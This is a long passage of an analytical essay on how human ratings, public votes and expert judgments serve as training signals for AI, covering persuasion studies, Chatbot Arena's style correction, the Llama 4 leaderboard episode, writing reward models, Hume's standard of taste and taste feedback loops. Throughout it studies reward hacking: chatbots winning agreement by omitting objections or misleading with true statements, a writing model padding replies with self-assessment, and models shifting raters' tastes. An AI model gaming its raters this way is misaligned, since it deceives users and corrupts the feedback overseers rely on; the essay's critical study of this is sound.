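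The test matters because it affects how much evidence a rater's change of mind provides. Suppose someone with no opinion about meat learns only that the chatbot changed a rater's mind. If the chatbot persuades 60 of 100 raters whether it argues for the correct view or the incorrect one, the odds that the new view is correct stay at 1 to 1. If it persuades 60 of 100 when it argues for the correct view but only 25 of 100 when it argues for the incorrect one, the odds become 60 to 25, a probability of about 71%.

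Failing the test doesn't refute the view. A good barrister might win the same case for either side, and the defendant would still be guilty or innocent. The raters can also examine the argument itself, which tells them more than the number of people it persuaded. Passing the test is weak evidence if the audience favoured one side from the start. People who enjoy meat may be easy to convince that eating it is acceptable, whether or not it is.

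### Were the claims accurate?

Moral arguments often rely on disputed facts, such as whether fish feel pain or how healthy a meatless diet is. Raters are bad at checking these facts during a conversation. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with changes in opinion.

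Asking people to rate the arguments may not help. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the strength of the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 on average when it promoted a conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. A company that used those ratings as a reward would have trained its model to mislead people. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, the AI that argued against the theories received better overall evaluations.

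Fact-checkers can catch false claims, but they can't establish that an argument is sound. The AI that had to be accurate still increased belief in conspiracy theories, apparently in part by misleading people with true statements, as the shopping chatbots did. The comparison between meat-eaters and slaveholders would also pass a fact-check.

A rule against false claims may also do less in moral disputes than it did here. A fact-check classified 91% of the conspiracy theories as false, so the AI that promoted them had few good facts to use. Defenders and opponents of eating meat can both find plenty of accurate facts, so a chatbot that follows the rule might be almost equally persuasive on either side.

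### Does the change survive rebuttal and time?

Participants in the conspiracy experiments received a correction after the AI had misled them. In the first experiment, the correction lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it started. The company could similarly have a philosopher or farmer who defends eating meat reply to the chatbot's case against it. If the raters' average score then fell from 7 to 3, hearing only one side had probably persuaded them. If it fell only to 6, most of the change would have survived a challenge. The reply should come from someone other than the chatbot, because a chatbot trained to win agreement could learn to raise only weak objections.

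How long a new view lasts is a less reliable test. In a follow-up to the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

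The raters in the story talked to the chatbot throughout the month, so their second score doesn't show what they would think without it. To find out, the company would have to stop the conversations and ask again later. Even then, whether the change lasted wouldn't show whether it was right, since prejudices can last a lifetime and people forget good arguments. A rater who has made vegetarian friends may also keep the new view because of them, whatever she now thinks of the argument.

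### Do people who never used the model agree?

People who haven't thought about the question are a poor comparison, because they may simply repeat the view that the raters started with. Early opponents of slavery would have failed such a test. It is better to ask people who have heard strong arguments on both sides from other sources. The company might compare three groups, with these invented results:

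| Raters | First score | Score a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the question with the chatbot | 3 | 7 |
| Read the best case for each side, written by people | 3 | 5 |
| Did neither | 3 | 3 |

The arguments alone seem to account for about two of the four extra points. The other two may come from the chatbot's skill in answering individual doubts, its one-sidedness, or the large number of claims it can make. The company could test the last explanation by limiting the chatbot to short, slow messages, as in the debating experiment.

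Even if ethicists were consulted, someone would still have to choose which ones to use as judges. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The system could only approximate what that ethicist would advise, and it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A panel of animal-rights philosophers and a panel of livestock farmers would probably give the chatbot's answer very different scores. Agreement between the two panels would be much stronger evidence than agreement within either one.

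### A good argument from a bad incentive

The reward model in the 2025 political experiments scored replies only by how much they would change someone's opinion. This kind of training rewards a chatbot whenever raters come to agree with it. The chatbot would use the comparison with slaveholders if that worked better than the comparison between dogs and pigs, and it would leave out a strong objection if mentioning it made raters less likely to agree.

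If a chatbot was trained only to win agreement, there is good reason to check its arguments carefully, but they aren't necessarily wrong. A lawyer paid only for acquittals can still find an alibi that proves the client innocent. Similarly, the chatbot may arrive at the comparison between dogs and pigs because many people find it convincing. Whether that argument works depends on its premises and the replies to it, which the raters can assess without knowing how the chatbot was trained.

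Conversely, a model whose reward has nothing to do with agreement can repeat a bad argument it picked up from human writing. If the raters believe it, the company has a mistake to correct, even though the model has not gamed anything.

The incentive matters most to people who see only the result, such as the company, which sees thousands of ratings and can't examine the reasoning behind each one. If the company knows that training selected the chatbot's replies for their power to change ratings, it should treat a rise from 3 to 7 as a sign of persuasion until it has other evidence that the answer is good.

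### Using the changed ratings in training

If the company trains on the new average of 7, it rewards the chatbot for a month of persuasion as if the chatbot had written a better answer. Further training would then favour whatever changed the raters' minds, and the chatbot might next persuade them of a worse view. Training on the original average of 3 would avoid this but lock in the raters' earlier views.

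The score of 5 from people who read both sides is a better choice. These raters can still change their minds, but the chatbot can't raise the score by talking to them. The company still has to decide what counts as the best case for each side, and it could let vegetarians and meat-eaters each approve the case for their own position.

Someone might object that this discards the judgment of the people who have thought longest about the question. If the chatbot taught them well, their 7 is better informed than the 5. The company could let them hear the rebuttal, wait some months without further conversations, and then use their scores to evaluate answers from unrelated models. It shouldn't use those scores to reward the chatbot that persuaded them or a later version of it, because that would restore the incentive.

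Another approach is to stop rewarding the chatbot for its conclusion. Raters could judge whether an answer about meat gets the facts right, gives the best arguments on each side and identifies what remains in dispute. People who disagree about meat can often agree about these qualities, and changing raters' moral views would do little to improve the chatbot's ratings. But a chatbot trained to stay neutral on every moral question would also stay neutral on slavery. On some questions, the company has to decide that one answer is right and defend that decision with reasons other than the ratings.

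The company can still use the changed ratings to serve the people who gave them. A rater who has stopped eating meat will want different recipes, and the chatbot can provide them without the company treating her new diet as evidence that the earlier answer was right.

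## Public votes and expert readers as standards of taste

A company that stops rewarding moral answers for winning agreement can still judge their facts and arguments. But the comparison site Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by votes alone. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The research group LMSYS launched the site in 2023, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

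### How votes become a rank

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models, but it scores each AI model rather than each answer. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests with the lower-scoring model.

In August 2024 the operators asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high, and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, answered by adding style to the formula. In simplified form, with β for a model's score, the log-odds that model A beats model B are

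β(A) − β(B) + γz, where z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (sum of both lengths).

The number γ measures how much voters favour longer answers. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes a 20-word gap matter more between answers of 20 and 40 words (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). The researchers added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

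Suppose a wordy model writes answers three times as long as a terse model's, so that z = 0.5, and wins 60% of the votes between them. If γ = 1, length contributes 0.5 to the wordy model's log-odds of winning, which are 0.41. Without this contribution, it would win about 48% of the votes and rank below the terse model.

The real correction had similar effects. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose and tied for first place on hard prompts. Length mattered far more than formatting. Style was only part of what had held Claude back, and Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* also points to Claude refusing too many requests.

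Li and colleagues warn that correcting for style could also remove some quality. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and often better, and researchers can't tell from past votes whether voters were rewarding the length or the quality. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials to find out.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score. It ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Chatbot Arena's operators then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

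Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the result did not apply to the open model.

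The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests and changed their policies. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It is odd that this needed to be disclosed, since the site ranks models by human preference.

Critics complained that Meta advertised one model with another model's score, which is misleading however quality is defined. They also objected to how the experimental version won its votes. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human annotation, that version replied to "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis. If votes define quality, this second objection fails, because the experimental version was the second-best model. Meta's mistake would then be releasing the other one.

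### Choosing the best of 27

Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. It also found that some developers could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

A model's score depends both on how much voters like it and on luck in who happened to vote. Choosing the model with the highest score therefore also selects for luck. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

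Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. That is correct, but it also means luck alone can move a model several places. LMArena was more convincing about the size of the advantage from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues had simulated it with an assumed spread of scores, and their results are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,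 and said that it disappears as new votes arrive.

LMArena also said that any developer could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Willison thought the operators' first replies had avoided the main problem, that companies could hide their failed entries.

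New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing the version voters like best. LMArena regards this remaining gain as a real improvement, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard at least part of it as overfitting to the site. When they trained a model on more Arena data, its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that an AI judges that test, so the result isn't evidence about human votes. Even if humans judged the test, the two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether pleasing Arena voters is the goal or only evidence of reaching it.

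### What the style correction assumes

If votes define quality, an answer that wins because it is longer is the better answer, and subtracting the effect of length makes the ranking worse. Correcting for length improves the ranking only if voters were supposed to judge something other than which answer they preferred.

Arena's operators subtract the effect of headings and bold text from the votes, but not the effect of true statements, which presumably win votes too. They have decided that a vote should reward accuracy but not bullet points. For a question about tax law, most people would agree. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding public votes unreliable, but anyone can check that example against the film.

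Another defence is that the correction may estimate the voters' own more careful judgment. Someone who votes after skimming two long answers might, after reading them properly, wish that length had counted for less. The operators could test this by asking voters to read both answers again and comparing their second votes with the corrected ranking.

Neither defence works well when style is what the user asked for. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the correction to emojis and tone, which lowered the rank of the experimental Llama 4. Very cheerful answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers had also beaten them, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. Correcting for harsh tone discounts much of what makes a comic insult good.

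*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on public votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries. But there may be few typical users. Individual rankings for 115 active Arena users differ greatly from the overall ranking, so a model can rank first overall without being most users' favourite.

### Lay readers and trained writers

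Readers judge poems largely on style, so subtracting it would leave little to rank. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, a model now long outdated. Their 1,634 participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

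Another 696 people rated the poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems generally preferred the AI's. Those who believed a poem came from an AI gave it lower ratings, regardless of who had written it. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

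Most of these readers seldom read poetry. A critic could say that they missed what makes T. S. Eliot good, while a defender of lay taste could say that they got what they wanted, a poem they could understand. The study had no expert readers, so it can't settle this. It also gives little reason to suspect hacking, since nobody had trained ChatGPT on these readers' ratings.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) had 159 expert and lay readers compare passages without knowing who had written them. Three AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes wrote the passages, which were up to 450 words long and in the styles of 50 award-winning authors.

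When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for the AI's writing quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers had mixed preferences. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Lay readers shifted in the same direction.

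A statistical analysis linked the experts' change of verdict to the new passages having fewer typical AI habits, such as frequent clichés. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The experts may have preferred the new passages because clichés are bad writing. They may also have marked the earlier ones down because they recognised them as AI writing from the clichés. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding the same clichés to passages the experts knew were written by people and checking whether the ratings fell as far.

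The experts' approval rose sharply, although the fine-tuning did not aim for it. The model learned to predict the next words in an author's books, so nothing in its training rewarded tricks that work on experts. A publisher would reward such tricks if it generated hundreds of passages and kept those its expert panel liked best.

### Reward models that miss the taste they predict

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether reward models can predict taste in writing. It has 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese texts, including poems, stories, speeches and advertisements. To remove easy clues, the researchers excluded texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and tried to match the two texts in each pair for length.

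Trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original work good enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. Four standard reward models, which output a single number, picked the favoured text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Such models reach about 95% on the objective tasks in an older test, where they can detect factual errors or unsafe content.

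Three reward models that wrote out their reasoning before choosing did better, averaging about 65%. The 81.8% in the paper's summary is the highest score any of the three reached on English texts alone.

Several details weaken the comparison. One of the four ordinary reward models was built for mathematics. Two of them have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error. The texts were also loosely matched for length, with the favoured English ones averaging 1,450 words and the others 840. This difference probably doesn't explain the poor scores, because a model biased towards longer texts should have scored better because of it.

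If the 52.7% figure is roughly right, a reward model would push training towards the annotators' taste in about 53% of such comparisons and away from it in the other 47%. A writing model could exploit these errors even if the annotators' approval is all that makes a story good.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to write, mainly in Chinese, using a reward model that gave a single score. Some of its replies became largely unreadable, yet it earned the highest score of any model tested in the paper on WritingBench, a public test with automatic grading. It also added long explanations of how well it had met the request, which took up about 22% of the average reply. Such explanations took up less than 5% in a version trained with a reward model that compared two texts and gave reasons.

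The difference was much smaller when the researchers started with a model that already wrote well. People compared the results on 166 requests. They preferred the version trained with reasons on 28 and the single-score version on 18, and saw no difference on the other 120.

Writing tasks also contain requirements that don't depend on taste. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, give the example of an advertising slogan that must start with "X" and have no more than 15 words. A reward model for writing quality can score a slogan that breaks those rules at 9.0 and one that follows them at 8.9. When they trained a model on writing quality alone, its success rate on checkable instructions fell from 83.4% to 80.4%.

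Better reward models leave less to exploit. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for stories, which agreed with professional screenwriters' choices 68% of the time. Some of the remaining 32% may reflect differences between screenwriters rather than model errors, so even a model that perfectly predicted one screenwriter's choices might not match another's.

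### Hume's true judges

David Hume faced a similar conflict in his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Beauty seems to depend on the reader's feelings, and a feeling can't be false. Yet Hume thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. His answer was that some people judge better than others, and that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the "true judges". They need five qualities:

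- good sense, to see how the parts of a work serve its purpose;
- delicacy, to notice small differences;
- practice in judging works of that kind;
- experience of comparing many works;
- freedom from prejudice.

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste a wine. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

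The clichés in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study resemble that key, because the experts reacted to something that others could then find in the text and count. But the key proves only that there was leather and iron in the wine, not that tasting of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, a reader who likes familiar phrases could admit that the experts notice more of them and still enjoy the passage.

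Critics have long objected that Hume's account is circular. Good works are those that true judges approve, but true judges seem to be people with practice in judging good works. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can debate with evidence. Peter Kivy developed this reply in *Hume's Standard of Taste: Breaking the Circle* (1967), arguing that people can recognise some of a true judge's five qualities outside art. For example, a person who can detect faint flavours has a delicate palate, regardless of which wines anyone thinks are good.

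This makes it possible to find the judges without first deciding which poems are good, but it does not explain why others should follow them. In *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), Jerrold Levinson calls this the real problem. His answer begins with works that have pleased readers across many generations and cultures. Critics who appreciate those works best are likely to be good guides to other rewarding works, so a reader who follows them can expect richer experiences. The answer depends on trusting the test of time, and a sceptic will reply that schools and publishers also influenced which works survived. It also requires readers to care about pleasures they have not yet had, much as following an ideal adviser does.

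Hume's requirement that critics be free from prejudice conflicts with the earlier test, in which the rater learns the truth about an output and rates it again. Porter and Machery's participants rated poems lower when they believed an AI had written them. By the earlier test, the higher ratings could have depended on ignorance. Hume thought a critic should set aside friendship or hostility towards an author, so he might say that believing the poet was an AI had prejudiced the participants. Which interpretation is right depends on whether a poem is only a set of words or also something one person says to another.

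Hume did not think his judges could settle every dispute. He accepted that a reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that nobody is to blame for such differences.

### Gaming a vote, a verdict or one reader

One prompt in WritingPreferenceBench asks for a poem about a grandmother's old kitchen refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Suppose a company trains a model to write this poem, and the model learns to use regular rhymes and end with a comforting moral.

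If a company wants its model to win public votes, and voters like the rhymes and the moral of the model's poem, the model has succeeded. A critic who finds the poem sentimental is applying a different standard. The company could still game the vote by publishing a lucky score, paying for fake votes or entering one model and selling another. In each case, the published rank would not accurately reflect how much voters like the model on sale.

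Under an expert standard, popularity with the public doesn't count for or against the poem. The danger is that the model learns which features hurried experts associate with serious poetry. It might drop the rhymes, break its lines in surprising places and add an obscure reference to Homer. If the judges withdrew their praise after discussing what the reference added, the model had gamed their first verdict. If they still admired the poem afterwards, showing that the model had gamed their approval would take other evidence, such as a prejudice they all shared.

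The poem might also have only one intended reader, the woman who asked for it because she misses her grandmother. If it pleases her, neither voters nor experts can show that she is wrong to like it. But suppose the model tells her that it wrote every line for her, when it gives the same poem to everyone who mentions a grandmother. If she values the poem less once she finds out, the model gamed her approval by her own standard. If she rereads it knowing this and still wants to keep it, other people's dislike of the rhymes gives her no reason to change her rating.

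## Models that change the tastes of later raters

Public voters, expert critics and the woman who wanted a poem about her grandmother's refrigerator all judge by tastes they acquired from earlier reading. As AI models write more of what people read, they may influence those tastes, and so the ratings that developers use to train later models. The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on today's ratings, which favour a certain style.
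2. People read a great deal of the model's writing in that style.
3. Some of them come to like the style more than they did.
4. The developer trains the next model on their new ratings.

Nobody has to deceive a rater for this to happen, and no model has to plan it.

### Ten rounds without a change in the writing

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how far the loop could go. Readers choose between style A, which ends every piece with a clear lesson, and style B, which leaves the ending open. At first 55% prefer A. Training favours the winner, so the model writes only A. In each round, a tenth of the readers who still prefer B come to prefer A. After n rounds, the share who prefer A is

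1 − 0.45 × 0.9ⁿ.

After ten rounds this figure is about 84%, although the model writes exactly as it did at the start. If the developer fitted the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1 to each round's comparisons, A's lead over B would grow from 0.20 to 1.68 points. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had become a much better writer.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

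| What changes in the example | Share who prefer A after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% |
| People read less of the model's writing, so only 3% of B's supporters change their minds each round | 67% |
| 5% of A's supporters tire of it each round | 64%, levelling off at 67% |
| 10% of A's supporters tire of it each round | 51%, levelling off at 50% |
| 51% prefer A at the start | 83% |
| 49% prefer A at the start, so the model writes only B | 17% |
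| The model writes A 55% of the time and B 45%, and each style wins converts in proportion | 55% |

An initial difference of two percentage points can decide which style dominates. A survey of 1,000 raters has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so that style might dominate by chance.

If 15% of A's supporters tire of it each round, most readers prefer B after two rounds and the model switches to B. If B's supporters tire of it just as quickly, the majority then changes every round, and tastes cycle as fashions do.

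The row with 55% in each column shows that the drift comes from always writing the more popular style. When the model instead writes both styles in proportion to their support, about 2.5% of all readers move in each direction per round, so the shares stay the same.

### A side effect or a hack

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) proposes the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes of this kind. A distributional shift is a change in the data a system encounters, and it is auto-induced if the system's own predictions or behaviour cause it. The recommender that used football coverage to make its readers' clicks more predictable would be one example. The paper describes an incentive to change users as hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and warns that changing the training method could reveal it.

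In the ten-round example, the incentive to change readers' tastes stays hidden. Each round of training fits the current ratings, and the model writes A because most readers already like it. But suppose the developer releases five models to separate groups of readers, waits a year and keeps the model whose readers are most satisfied. This rewards models for changing readers' tastes to suit their writing, even if the developer only meant to find the best writer.

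Whether the higher approval counts as reward hacking depends on why training selected the style. In the ten-round example, training selected style A because it pleased most readers, which is what the ratings were meant to reward, and the converts were a side effect. In the year-long trial, training may select a style because it changes readers' tastes, which is a hack if the developer wanted good writing. In both cases, the rise from 55% to 84% isn't evidence that the writing improved, though it may still be good news if the converts learned to see something in style A that they had missed.

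### AI's favourite words in podcasts

AI's effect on people's own language is easiest to measure in single words. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to polish human-written texts and recorded which words became more common. For the early models, "delve" was at or near the top of the list, which also included "showcase" and "intricacies".

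The researchers then searched for such words in 824,634 podcast episodes, in an analysis that now runs to April 2026. They kept only conversations that sounded spontaneous, because a chatbot might have written a scripted one. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

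Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than this estimate (95% interval 22 to 63%). The figure was 31% for business podcasts and 9% for a general sample, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

"Delve" then declined, and in the last six months of data it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then, many people knew the word as a sign of AI writing and may have avoided it, like the readers who tire of style A. But OpenAI's newer models also used it less, so we can't tell from the podcasts how much of the decline came from avoidance. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

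Yakura and colleagues also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

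That last choice is the closest the study comes to a rating, because participants picked the word they preferred. But they did so minutes after the game, and a person can get used to saying "mug" without thinking it makes a text better. The study also doesn't show that raters' approval taught the models to favour "delve". Yakura and colleagues attribute the models' vocabulary to a mixture of training data, reinforcement and alignment goals, in a process that companies keep private.

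### Opinions and variety

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant influenced the opinions in the posts. It also influenced participants' answers in a survey afterwards.

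The survey result matters more for the loop, since an assistant can change a post just by supplying sentences that its user accepts. However, the researchers chose the assistant's opinion, whereas in the loop it would come from earlier raters.

Studies of whether language models make writing less varied face a similar difficulty. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Padmakumar and He, and by Anderson and colleagues, as evidence that groups produce less varied work when they use language models. But if a hundred people accept the same suggestion, their essays will resemble one another even if nobody's taste has changed. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to test what the writers like after they stop using the assistant.

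Qiu and colleagues studied more of the loop than the others, but for beliefs and values instead of taste. In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user has some private evidence. The AI learns from the users' opinions and gives them back a combined opinion, which they treat as independent evidence although it partly repeats their own. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own opinion. The group becomes confident of a wrong answer if

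(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and trust of 0.11 in both directions, the left side is 1.21 and the group locks in an error. With trust of 0.09, it is 0.81 and the group finds the right answer. The researchers add that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows, and that outside evidence can pull a group away from lock-in. Taste has fewer such checks than a numerical estimate, because no measurement can show that a reader is wrong to have come to like endings with a lesson.

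The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority that summed up the group's views. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended near one extreme. The same language model played the authority and its listeners, and the researchers told the listeners how much to trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows how lock-in could happen but provides little evidence of how likely it is among real people.

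Their real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

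Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may also write about a narrower range of ideas because they have learned which tasks a chatbot does well, not because their values have changed.

Recommender systems have run a similar loop for longer. They learn from clicks and then choose what people see next. Qiu and colleagues list randomised trials, observational studies and simulations in which recommenders narrowed or polarised users' views, as well as studies that found the opposite. Systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. Recommenders adapt to each user, while chatbots mostly learn from all users together. A chatbot could therefore draw a whole population towards one style, whereas a recommender would push groups apart.

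None of these studies tests whether a model can change raters' taste in a way that then shapes later models. Researchers would have to show that people who read more of a model's prose later rate its style more highly, and that a successor trained on their ratings writes more in that style.

### Paintings that people see again and again

Experiments with paintings come closer to measuring taste. The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more simply because one has encountered it before. In a 2003 study, the psychologist James Cutting used 51 pairs of Impressionist paintings, each pair by the same artist. Over 21 lectures, he showed students the less often reproduced painting in each pair four times and the other once, for about two seconds each time and without comment.

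An earlier class, which had not seen the paintings in lectures, preferred the more familiar one 57% of the time. The class that had seen them in lectures preferred it 48% of the time. In a separate test, children aged six to nine, who had probably seen few Impressionist paintings, showed no preference for the more familiar ones. If adults prefer famous paintings only because they are better, seeing the less famous ones for a few seconds should not have changed their preferences.

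All of those paintings were by respected artists. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment comparing paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais with those of Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work critics have called kitsch. More than 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*. One group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times before rating them, and a control group saw them only when rating them. Exposure made students like Kinkade's paintings less but did not have this effect for Millais's.

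Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure on what people like depends on artistic value. If that also holds for prose, it limits the feedback loop between models and raters, because a bad style would lose supporters as people read more of it. If familiarity alone determines what people like, raters will come to prefer the most common style even if it is bad.

In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, Cutting objects that one painter can't represent all bad art. He thinks a fair test needs at least two bad artists and two good ones, all from the same period. He accepts that exposure might work differently for good and bad art, and notes that overexposure is a well-known effect.

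The experiments also tested liking for pictures that people had already seen, not for new pictures in the same style, as Nanay notes in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*. But the loop requires people's liking to extend to texts they haven't read, because a successor model writes new ones. Nanay suggests that liking extends in this way for film critics who saw many European modernist films in the 1960s and now like recent films with similar composition, but he did not test this example.

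Cutting mentions an experiment in which people came to like Chinese characters and polygons they had seen before and, to a smaller extent, new ones of the same kind. The experiment gives some support for the step, though liking a polygon is very different from admiring a style of prose.

### Learning to appreciate a style or getting used to it

Neither experiment with paintings shows whether people had learned to appreciate the work or had just got used to it. Cutting showed paintings for two seconds without explaining them, which left little time to learn, so familiarity is the more natural explanation of his result. The students who came to like Kinkade's paintings less may have noticed faults in them or grown bored of them. Nanay adds that participants in such experiments usually answer within a second, whereas the philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours in front of a painting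 before he judged it.

Meskin and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for more bad art for later experiments. They considered the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped his pictures because, after a while, they "grew on us". By the researchers' rough test, people should like bad art less as they see more of it, so these pictures were not bad. But the researchers may only have become used to them.

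A better test would measure whether exposure makes people more discerning. Suppose that readers at first give skilful pieces in style A an average of 6 out of 10, and clumsy ones 5. After a year of reading style A, there are two ways the average for all the pieces might rise from 5.5 to 6.5:

| Readers | Skilful pieces | Clumsy pieces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| After getting used to the style | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
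| After learning to appreciate it | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

A developer who looked only at the average would miss the difference. Someone has to decide which pieces are skilful, but people who dislike a style can often help. A reader who hates rhyming verse can still hear when a line breaks its metre. Greater discernment among raters would still not show that style A is better than style B, since a person can become an excellent judge of a minor art.

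### Whose taste each remedy favours

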